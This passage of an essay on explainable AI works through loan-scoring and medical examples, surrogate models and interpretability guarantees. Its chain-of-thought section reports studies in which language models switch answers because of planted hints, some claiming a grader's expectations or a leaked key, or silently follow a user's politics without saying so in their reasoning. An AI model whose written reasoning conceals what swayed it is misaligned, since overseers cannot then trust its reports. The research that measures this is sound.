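This kind of reasoning suits someone who doubts part of the file. An applicant whose missed payment was a bank's error can see that income and debt would have led to a refusal anyway. The attribution, which assigns the missed payment 40% of the shortfall from the average applicant, doesn't make this obvious.

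### Why this rather than that

The counterfactual explanation assumed that the applicant wanted to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. But an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could have another alternative in mind, which philosophers call a foil. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the other. In one example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. They might want to know why she didn't leave it closed, open the window instead, or let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

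A foil is therefore more specific than the event not happening. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses the example of asking why Elmo drank the water. "Because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if it was drinking tea.

Knowing the foil makes a question easier to answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued that the answer then only needs to cite a relevant difference. Miller applies this to an imaginary program that identifies small creatures in pictures. An explanation of why it labelled one a beetle and not a spider only needs to mention that the creature has six legs. A full explanation would also have to cover its eyes, wings and lack of a sting.

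Foils can involve another outcome, another person or another time. The applicant could ask about all three.

| The applicant's question | Comparison, which scores 50 | What accounts for the 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | The same file with debt of 10 | Debt: 20 |
| Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour? | Income 60, debt 30, no missed payments | Income: 10; missed payment: 10 |
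| Why did you refuse me now but approve me last year? | Income 40, debt 20, no missed payments | Debt: 10; missed payment: 10 |

The answer about the neighbour leaves out debt, although debt is the only factor that could have reversed the refusal on its own. All three answers would be true, but the applicant might find only one of them useful.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, distinguishes questions that compare an event with a hypothetical alternative, such as an approval that never happened, from questions that compare two real events. The question about the neighbour is the second kind, and it leads naturally to reasoning from similar past cases. The applicant doesn't need to know anything about the formula to argue that the lender should treat like cases alike.

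The weakness of this reasoning is that it depends heavily on which cases someone picks. Another successful applicant might also have scored 50, with an income of 44, debt of 12 and one missed payment. In that comparison, debt accounts for 18 of the 20 points, income for two and the missed payment for none. A lender could steer the applicant towards either conclusion by choosing the comparison.

The loan officer can't learn from recent similar cases whether people like this applicant repay their loans, because the lender has refused everyone who scored 30 since it introduced the formula. Those cases can show that the lender treated these applicants consistently, but the officer would need older records, or any loans made as exceptions, to judge whether refusing them was wise.

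### Working out what someone is asking

People usually leave the foil unsaid. When somebody asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people identify the foil, the alternative that somebody asking "why?" has in mind. They had 200 people in the United States read 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose the foil from several alternatives. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could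 happen next.

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people look for the alternative that the questioner would have expected, now that everyone knows the outcome. This is plausible, but asking people what could have happened instead is close to asking them for the foil directly, so some of the high correlation may come from the similarity of the questions.

They then gave the stories to four language models, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. Since each story had three options, random guessing would match about five. The models' choices of foil also didn't reliably fit their own judgements of what could have happened instead. But the models had to answer with a single letter, so a model that can reason before answering might do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest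 that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

Even when the foil is clear, there may be several true answers. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, propose judging an answer by how much it helps the listener achieve their goals. They require an explanation to cite a cause, then compare how well the listener can expect to do with and without it.

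In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch causes fires, drought causes them, either is enough, or it takes both. In fact, it takes both. "Because of the thatch" rules out only the possibility that drought alone causes fires, and "because of the drought" rules out only the possibility that thatch alone does. Both answers are true and equally informative, but Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, so hearing about the thatch helps him more.

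The size of the benefit depends on how Bob makes decisions. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth −1 if thatch plays any part in causing fires, and +1 if it plays none. If he always chose the option that was better on average, he would replace the roof whether he heard either answer or none. Harding and colleagues therefore also model listeners who choose less reliably. If their rationality parameter is 1 and Bob takes the answer literally, he has a 62% chance of replacing the roof if he hears no explanation, 73% if he hears about the thatch, and 58% if he hears about the drought. The answer about the drought is true, but it leaves him slightly worse off than no explanation because it makes the thatch seem more likely to be harmless.

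The same approach helps with an old puzzle about a fatal road accident. A doctor attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, and a carriage-builder to faulty brakes. Harding and colleagues think each of them describes the part of one set of causes that their listeners need. Debt is the most useful cause for the refused applicant to hear about when planning another application, but someone deciding whether to dispute the missed payment would rather know that correcting it raises the score only to 40.

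### Questions without a foil

Most of the writers Miller surveys think every why-question has a foil, but Van Bouwel and Weber think people also ask plain why-questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Räz also argues that some explanations aren't contrastive.

An applicant might simply ask, "Why did I get this score?" If the model is as simple as the loan formula, a description of it answers the question for any foil about the inputs the applicant has in mind. Räz points out that people who can grasp a whole model therefore don't need separate counterfactual explanations, which become useful when the model is too complicated to grasp that way.

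The applicant might also ask which facts the lender used. This isn't a why-question, and Räz admits that calling the answer an explanation departs from the usual definition. But the answer includes facts that helped determine the score, and the applicant could use it to discover that the file includes a payment the bank wrongly recorded as missed.

Räz's most practical worry is that a foil can hide what most needs explaining. A lender that only tells applicants how their files would have to differ for a different decision is taking its formula for granted. The applicant may want to know what formula the lender used, and then why it didn't choose another. A defender of foils could point out that this last question also has a foil, namely the other formula. Räz accepts this, but the applicant has to learn about the formula before asking the question, and a lender that had already fixed the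 foil would never have told them about the formula.

### Asking whether the rule is a good one

A justification gives reasons for thinking that a decision is good. As Miller notes, it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. An explanation of how a decision was reached also need not justify it, as Krishnan's comparison with firing neurons showed. For example, the applicant's sum explains the score without justifying it.

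To justify the penalty for a missed payment, the lender would have to show that a missed payment should lower the score by ten points, as much as an income lower by 20 or debt higher by 10. The lender can test this with repayment records. If the penalty is right as a prediction, borrowers with the same score should default about equally often whether or not they have missed a payment. If, among borrowers with the same score, 5% of those with a missed payment default and 9% of those without one do, the penalty is too large.

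The pass mark needs a separate justification, because the way the score is calculated doesn't explain why the lender requires 50 and not 30. Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish predicting that someone will default from deciding not to lend to them, since a lender might accept a fairly high risk in return for a high interest rate. Repayment records can help the lender estimate what each pass mark would cost, but not decide which to choose.

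None of Zhou and Danks's three kinds of intelligibility quite covers this. Function-based intelligibility comes closest because it includes what the system is for and how well it works, but a person can fully understand a system's purpose and still object to it.

### How strong a causal claim is

An applicant, an engineer or a researcher can also draw a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The loan model can illustrate each level.

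- **Association:** do two things go together? The lender refuses people with missed payments more often than others. This could be true even if the formula ignored missed payments, because people who miss payments may also have more debt.
- **Intervention:** does changing one thing change another? The engineer sets missed payments to zero in 1,000 files and runs the formula again. If approvals rise from 600 to 680, missed payments affect the lender's decisions.
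- **Counterfactual:** would the change have made a difference in this particular case? For the refused applicant it would not, because the score would have risen only to 40.

So missed payments can affect decisions in general without having determined this one. Miller links the levels to everyday questions. Association helps answer what happened, intervention helps answer how it happened, and counterfactual reasoning helps answer why.

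Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to research on how language models work internally. Their main example is a model that declines harmful requests. The table shows what different findings would support.

| Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in one layer predicts whether the model will decline | Researchers can read the coming response from that layer | That layer makes the model decline |
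| Replacing the activity changes how often the model declines | The change has this effect on the requests they tested | This is *the* mechanism, or the change will work against new tricks |
| For one harmful request the model answered, a certain change would have made it decline | The change would have worked in that case | It would work in other cases |

Researchers often find that altering part of a network changes its behaviour, and describe that part as the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that this shows the part is sufficient to change the behaviour, not that it is necessary, because other parts might do the same job. Similarly, in the loan model, debt and the missed payment are together sufficient for a refusal, but removing the missed payment doesn't prevent one, because income and debt are sufficient too.

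Steering leads to a similar mistake. Researchers can make a model more polite by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity, but the pattern may mix politeness with other things or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The evidence is weaker still when researchers only check whether a written description of a component predicts when that component becomes active. Such descriptions can score well even for a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing.

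Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported, though not necessarily wrong. The researchers judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely. They call the exercise a pilot study.

They consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable at present. Anyone with a network's files can run the same request again with one component altered, and this seems enough to show whether a given edit would have changed a given output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make a similar point about decision systems, where one can change an input and watch what happens, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that experiments on neural networks are perfectly reproducible. But researchers usually want to make broader claims, such as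 that the model declined because it recognised a request as harmful. To test that, they would have to alter its recognition of harm and nothing else, and they rarely know which part of the network that is.

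## Does an explanation have to be true of the model?

If people judge an explanation by whether it helps somebody do something, a false explanation that helps should count as good. Zhou and Danks accept this consequence of their account.

Zhou and Danks reason that false beliefs can sometimes help people reach their goals. Suppose someone who uses a face recognition system has a slightly wrong idea of what it does. The idea does no harm if it leads to mistakes only in conditions this person never encounters. It may even be useful, because it is simpler than the truth or fits better with what the person expects. Zhou and Danks mainly have in mind simplifications that leave out irrelevant details, and they still think developers should tell the truth by default.

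### Who checks the cases nobody meets

Suppose the lender changes its program so that any income above 60 counts as 60. A loan officer in a town where nobody earns more than 60 hasn't heard about the change and still uses the old formula. The officer's belief about the program is false, but every score the officer works out is correct.

Then a company moves to town and pays its staff 70. One employee, with debt of 34 and no missed payments, applies for a loan. The officer's formula gives 50 + 35 − 34 = 51, which means approval, so the officer may tell the applicant to expect the money. But the program calculates 50 + 30 − 34 = 46 and rejects the application.

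Nobody was in a position to prevent this. The officer didn't know the formula had a limit, so he or she had no reason to watch for high incomes, and the engineer who added the limit knew nothing about the town. A good track record wouldn't have helped much either. If the officer had compared the formula with the program on 300 past applicants and found no mismatch, the usual 95% confidence bound would still allow mismatches for up to about 1% of applicants. That bound holds only if new applicants resemble the old ones, and they no longer did.

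The lender could have told the officer that the formula works for incomes up to 60, which is true. A simplification that states its limits contains almost nothing false, so Zhou and Danks's argument mostly supports short explanations rather than false ones. The exception is a falsehood that helps because it fits what people expect, but people are also less likely to check such an explanation.

### Idealisation in science

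Scientists knowingly use false models, and *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) argues that explanations of AI models can work in the same way. Fleisher's main example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many slightly altered versions of one input, runs the complex model on each and fits a weighted sum to the results. This weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the complex one, and its weights are supposed to show which features mattered.

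Critics object that a surrogate calculates its outputs differently from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say that people gain only "ersatz understanding" from it. Fleisher grants both facts but argues that a surrogate can still provide real understanding, as the ideal gas law does despite having the same two defects.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It assumes that molecules take up almost no space and don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the simple law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere and the corrected one about 0.995. In one litre, they give 22.4 and 19.8 atmospheres. Students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases.

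Fleisher describes three signs that a false assumption is an idealisation and not just a mistake. The assumption makes the model simple enough to grasp, shows that a factor makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value such as zero, or leaves out real causes so that one pattern stands out. A model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours shows the third sign. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefit of returning favours easier to see. Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME.

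The comparison is weakest on flagging. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so they read the zero in the gas law as "too small to matter here". A loan applicant who sees a zero beside "income" has no such knowledge to draw on. Under the lender's new rule, an applicant with an income of 65, debt of 35 and no missed payments scores 45. If LIME tries only incomes above 60, the score doesn't change, so LIME gives income no weight. The applicant might conclude that income doesn't matter, although a fall to 40 would lower the score by ten points.

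Physicists also know where the gas law stops working, because they have measured real gases. Anyone who can run the lender's program could find a surrogate's limits more easily, by comparing the two on thousands of made-up applications. The applicant can't do this. Fleisher says surrogates should earn trust as scientific models do, partly through accurate predictions, and admits that many may not deserve it yet. For example, different methods can disagree about which features mattered most for the same decision. Fleisher shows that a false explanation can produce understanding, but not how often this happens.

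### Rudin's argument for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite view in 2019. As Fleisher presents the argument, a surrogate that matched a complex model on every input would be just as accurate, so nobody would need the complex model. Any surrogate that people need must therefore differ from the model somewhere. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan quotes Rudin's claim that such explanations "must be wrong" and her conclusion that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin recommends models simple enough to understand and argues that, for many uses, they are about as accurate as opaque ones.

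The argument works against surrogates, but not every explanation is a surrogate. "With debt of 10, the lender would have approved you" describes the model's output for one input, rather than for every input. This explanation is incomplete, but it can be exactly true even of a network with a billion parameters, and the lender can check it by running the network once.

A surrogate is not necessarily wrong about the case being explained. Sullivan replies to Rudin that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

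That distinction is hard to make from a model's decisions alone. Suppose a lender's network penalises applicants from one neighbourhood, where people also tend to have more debt. A surrogate that uses only income, debt and missed payments might match 95% of the network's decisions by giving debt extra weight. Among 10,000 applicants, it would get 500 decisions wrong, and the lender could find those by running both models. But it would also attribute many refusals in that neighbourhood to debt when the network had based them on address, and comparing decisions wouldn't reveal this because both models refused the same people.

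Whether simple models are accurate enough depends on the task. On FICO's credit records, even a two-rule model came fairly close to a neural network in accuracy, and a lender could use more than two rules. Fleisher notes that many developers think neural networks are significantly better at recognising images and translating.

Grote thinks it may not be feasible to use only simple models in medicine, and prefers neural networks with some parts that clinicians can follow. His example is a network for analyzing mammograms by Barnett and colleagues (2021), whose design draws on how radiologists reason from cases. Rudin's advice seems most practical where there are few inputs and people already understand them, as in lending. It is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a language model, since no simple model does the same job.

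### When a convincing explanation is inaccurate

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who receives it. The two can conflict, as they do for the pneumonia model. Doctors would have found a faithful explanation absurd, because asthma lowered the model's predicted risk. An explanation in which asthma raised the predicted risk would have sounded right to them but hidden the fault.

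Some early evidence on this question came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network's prediction supposedly depends on. Grote says they appeal in medicine because they draw on what doctors already know, and that few papers on medical image recognition do without them. But he also cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), whose sanity checks showed that the maps were easy to fool. Some critics then abandoned post-hoc explanations in favour of models that are interpretable by design.

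Researchers now ask the same question about language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, reads like an explanation. To test whether it is faithful, researchers add a hint that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer after a text hint. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second classifier, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of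 82.6%.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

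The two columns differ most for the professor hint. The second classifier accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Reasoning can easily mention the professor's view without relying on it. Young didn't check either method against human labels. Some answers may also have switched by chance, since the weakest model got about a third of the questions wrong even without hints. In a chance switch, the hint had no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both methods found many unacknowledged hints.

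People who see only the final answer learn much less about what swayed the model. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), only about a third of 10,506 swayed responses mentioned the hint in the answer. Another 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning, and 11.8% didn't mention it at all.

Hints like these are blatant. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler influences on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board was voting on resettling refugees, and the model also received evidence of the user's political views. The evidence came either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the views.

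When an answer followed the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated the decision to follow it. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. They also calculated how often answers followed the preference silently:

Silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

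If half the answers follow the preference and the preference is mentioned in the reasoning for 60% of those, the silent share is the remaining 40% of that half, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. Evidence from a tool raised this share by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting models to name their sources and state how each one affected the answer narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. The main comparisons held when Gema and colleagues used a second judge, but the absolute rates depended on the judge.

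*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems possible, since a person who hears that an expert favours answer B may look harder at B, find a good argument for it and report only the argument. The argument would be enough for someone who wants to know whether B is right, but not for someone checking for improper influence.

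A different test measures the importance of individual reasoning steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small language models 50 times from each point in their written reasoning and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is included. In one geometry problem, two steps were both suggestions to look for a mistake. The first made no difference, while the second raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

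Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but often missed the important ones. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. A score of zero shows that the model didn't need the step at that point, but it doesn't prove that the step contributed nothing, because a restarted model can write the same idea again later.

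Explanations from outside observers have similar problems. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent find odd behaviour in language models, propose causes and test them by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had been causing the misreading. Karvonen and colleagues describe the agent's explanations as often compelling but think many are partly wrong, so they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead.

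They then gave another AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the feature the edit would change, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

### What a formal guarantee covers

All of these tests examine a limited number of cases, so they can't show that an explanation is accurate everywhere it needs to be. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead try to prove a limit on the error of stand-ins for parts of a language model, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers often base their interpretations on the stand-in's labelled features, so a poor stand-in may mislead them about the model.

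Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to a layer of the model if, for every input h in a given set, no number in the two outputs differs by more than δ:

|layer(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ

Suppose a layer outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and its stand-in outputs 0.9x. Their outputs differ by at most 0.2 for every x from 1 to 2, but by 0.9 at x = −1. A guarantee for the range from 1 to 2 covers infinitely many inputs but doesn't limit the error at −1.

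The paper's one formal proposition concerns a method for finding such guarantees. The method takes a "box" of inputs, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each number entering the layer. It calculates limits on the possible outputs of the layer and the stand-in, then on the difference between them. According to the proposition, if the method certifies a value of δ, the inequality holds for every input in the box. The proof assumes that the underlying verification software is sound, and Ladner and Althoff checked their additions to it in the proof checker Lean. The method can still fail to certify a true bound.

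The proposition covers cases nobody has seen, but only for one layer and one box. Ladner and Althoff build the boxes from the activity that a sample of rewordings produces at each layer, not yet from every possible rewording. They plan to verify a whole model but haven't done so yet. The proposition also doesn't show that people have labelled the features correctly, that the stand-in has a feature for everything an auditor needs to see, or how small δ must be before an interpretation is safe to use.

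In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the gap between model and stand-in was large and grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in cut its certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 for every input in the box.

Ladner and Althoff also replaced single words with synonyms in sentences given to five models. In the worst-affected layer, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 most active features remained, depending on the model and the stand-in. The model may have been computing something different after the change, so this doesn't prove that the stand-ins were unfaithful. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of these rewordings.

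Their most striking example is weaker than it looks. For a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory, four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and an attack removed all four. But the attack searched among blends of the internal activity produced by real rewordings of the request, and a blend might not match any sentence someone could type.

### Which purposes tolerate simplification

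An explanation that is false of the model does least harm when the person wants to learn about the subject rather than the model. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which involved carrying the 1, did not describe how Claude computed the sum, but a child learning to add could still use it and check each step on paper. An engineer trying to find out why the model gets some sums wrong would waste time looking for a carrying step that isn't there.

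The loan officer can also use a simplified formula for everyday predictions if somebody has compared it with the program on the kinds of applicants the officer sees and noted where it stops working. Someone must repeat the comparison whenever the program or the town changes. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again needs even less, because the advice has to work when the lender runs the program on the new application but doesn't have to describe how the program calculates.

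The rare cases that a simplified explanation leaves out may be the ones an auditor is looking for. A lender with something to hide could also deliberately choose a surrogate that hides it. A surrogate can still suggest where to look, but the auditor should confirm anything important by running the model itself. A model's written reasoning needs the same caution. It may mention an improper influence that the auditor can then investigate, but the model can also be influenced by something its reasoning never mentions.

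Zhou and Danks suggest that descriptions that aren't strictly true may also suit people affected by a decision. This is hard to accept for someone who wants to contest the decision. An officer with a bad formula will eventually notice wrong predictions, but a refused applicant gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Fleisher defends idealised explanations, but says that the reason a lender gives for a refusal must be what actually caused it. The lender can leave out details that made no difference. But if it cites debt when the network refused the applicant because of their neighbourhood, the applicant could prove the debt figure wrong and still not get the loan.

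## What do specialists need from an explanation?

Specialists with unrelated jobs can need similar explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare software that helps prevent medical errors at a patient's bedside with software that helps spot inappropriate language on social media. The clinician and the moderator know different things, but both have to decide quickly about a single patient or post. By contrast, a biologist with a large omics dataset, which may cover thousands of genes or proteins, wants to know the main patterns in the data and may have hours or days to study what a model found.

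Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest four ways in which such tasks differ. One is whether the person needs a global or a local explanation. An astronomer asking which features govern galaxy formation needs a global explanation, as does someone looking for bias, while someone justifying a single decision needs a local one. Another is how much time the person has to understand the explanation. Staff running an industrial plant have to understand it almost at once, but an investigator of discrimination can spend hours on it.

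Tasks also differ in what people have left unspecified, and how much. They may not have fully specified the inputs, the consequences of errors or the training procedure. With a self-driving car, one person may just be curious about how it makes decisions. An engineer may want to check that it drives safely in cities but be unable to list every danger. Another engineer may already have a list of sensor readings that could send the car ten centimetres off the road, and only need to go through it.

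The remaining dimension is expertise, which affects how people group information. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a group a cognitive chunk, and they treat chunks as the basic units of an explanation. They expect some experts to prefer a fairly large model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. A hospital ethicist might ask only whether the model's decisions are ethical.

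Doshi-Velez and Kim present these dimensions as hypotheses. To test them, they imagine a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could then look for hidden factors that make some tasks alike, much as a film site predicts what a viewer will enjoy from the ratings of similar viewers. But 20 tasks and 20 methods would take 400 experiments with real specialists, so Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest starting with simulated tasks that are easier to run and vary one factor at a time. Until researchers fill in enough of the table, the dimensions are better for showing that two tasks differ than for predicting which explanation will suit either.

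### A dangerous rule about asthma

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk came from a mid-1990s project, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the neural networks gave the patient who died a higher risk in 86% of cases, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

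The first sign of trouble came from a less accurate program that expressed what it had learned as rules. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. If they aren't admitted to hospital, they are at much higher risk.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by deleting asthma from the inputs or retraining without patients with asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and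 change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 items of information on each. Their model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. β₀ is a starting value. Each curve fⱼ gives one input's contribution, and each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of a pair of inputs. The loan formula is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and ten pairs, so a reviewer can see all of it in 56 graphs. It also scored slightly higher on the same ranking measure than the less readable methods in the comparison, with 85.7% against 84.6% for random forests, which combine many decision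 trees.

Caruana and colleagues, a team from Microsoft, LinkedIn, Columbia University and a New York hospital, reviewed the graphs themselves, comparing each with medical knowledge. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as they expected, but asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it. They suspected this was because patients with these three conditions receive care earlier or more aggressively. If they were right, the caution of the 1990s was justified, because asthma had not been the only problem.

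The graph for heart rate looked odd as well. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, but the curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the team checked the data, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The records apparently gave every normal heart rate as 0.

After reading the graphs, the reviewers could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other graphs. This edit would probably lower the model's score on the old records, where patients with asthma did die less often, so the reviewers would have to trust their medical knowledge over the test. Retraining the model without asthma would be less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same effect from inputs such as wheezing.

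Reading graphs this way catches errors that surprise the reader, but it can miss errors that fit the reader's expectations. If doctors had also treated cancer patients somewhat more aggressively than others, the graph would understate the danger of cancer but still slope the way everyone expects, so nobody would question it. The graphs also don't show why a pattern exists. When a graph shows that chronic lung disease lowers the predicted risk, someone still has to find out from the hospital whether those patients were treated sooner.

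### Why one patient's explanation can look reasonable

A clinician at the bedside would see only the contributions for one patient. In the example below, the two contributions for age match the real model's graph, and the other numbers are invented. The model converts the total to a risk with the logistic regression formula, risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total).

| | Aged 86, with cancer and asthma | Aged 40, with asthma |
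|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| Cancer | +0.60 | 0 |
| Asthma | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | −1.35 | −2.55 |
| Predicted risk of death | 21% | 7% |
| Predicted risk without the asthma term | 24% | 9% |

Suppose the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of 8% or more. It admits the older patient, and the explanation sensibly attributes the high risk to cancer and old age. An explanation that listed only the two largest contributions wouldn't mention asthma.

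The hospital sends the younger patient home, although the patient would have been above the threshold without the asthma term. The summary "Low risk, mainly because the patient is 40" is accurate and sounds right, but it doesn't mention asthma. A clinician who saw the full list might notice the minus sign beside asthma, but would have only minutes to question it and no way of knowing whether it applied to every patient or only this one.

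A reviewer with the global explanation can see the asthma rule on one graph, with no patient waiting. With only local explanations, the reviewer would have to read through individual patients' explanations until the pattern became obvious. But the graph doesn't show how much harm the rule would do, and for some patients, such as the 86-year-old, the rule changes nothing. To estimate the harm, reviewers would have to run the model on individual patients with and without the asthma term and count how many fell below the threshold because of it.

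### Teaching chess grandmasters by example

A chess grandmaster wants an explanation of a chess program to play better, not to approve or repair the program, so a good explanation is one the grandmaster can learn from. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

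AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues recorded the activity inside its network along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity on a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For instance, if z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 2), then v = (1, 0) passes, because 3 is more than 1, while v = (0, 1) fails. Among the lists that passed, the search favoured those with few entries other than zero. Each such list is a candidate concept, something the preferred plan has more of than its rivals. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

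To find the teachable concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each candidate, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped any concept that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates remain.

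Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

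| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
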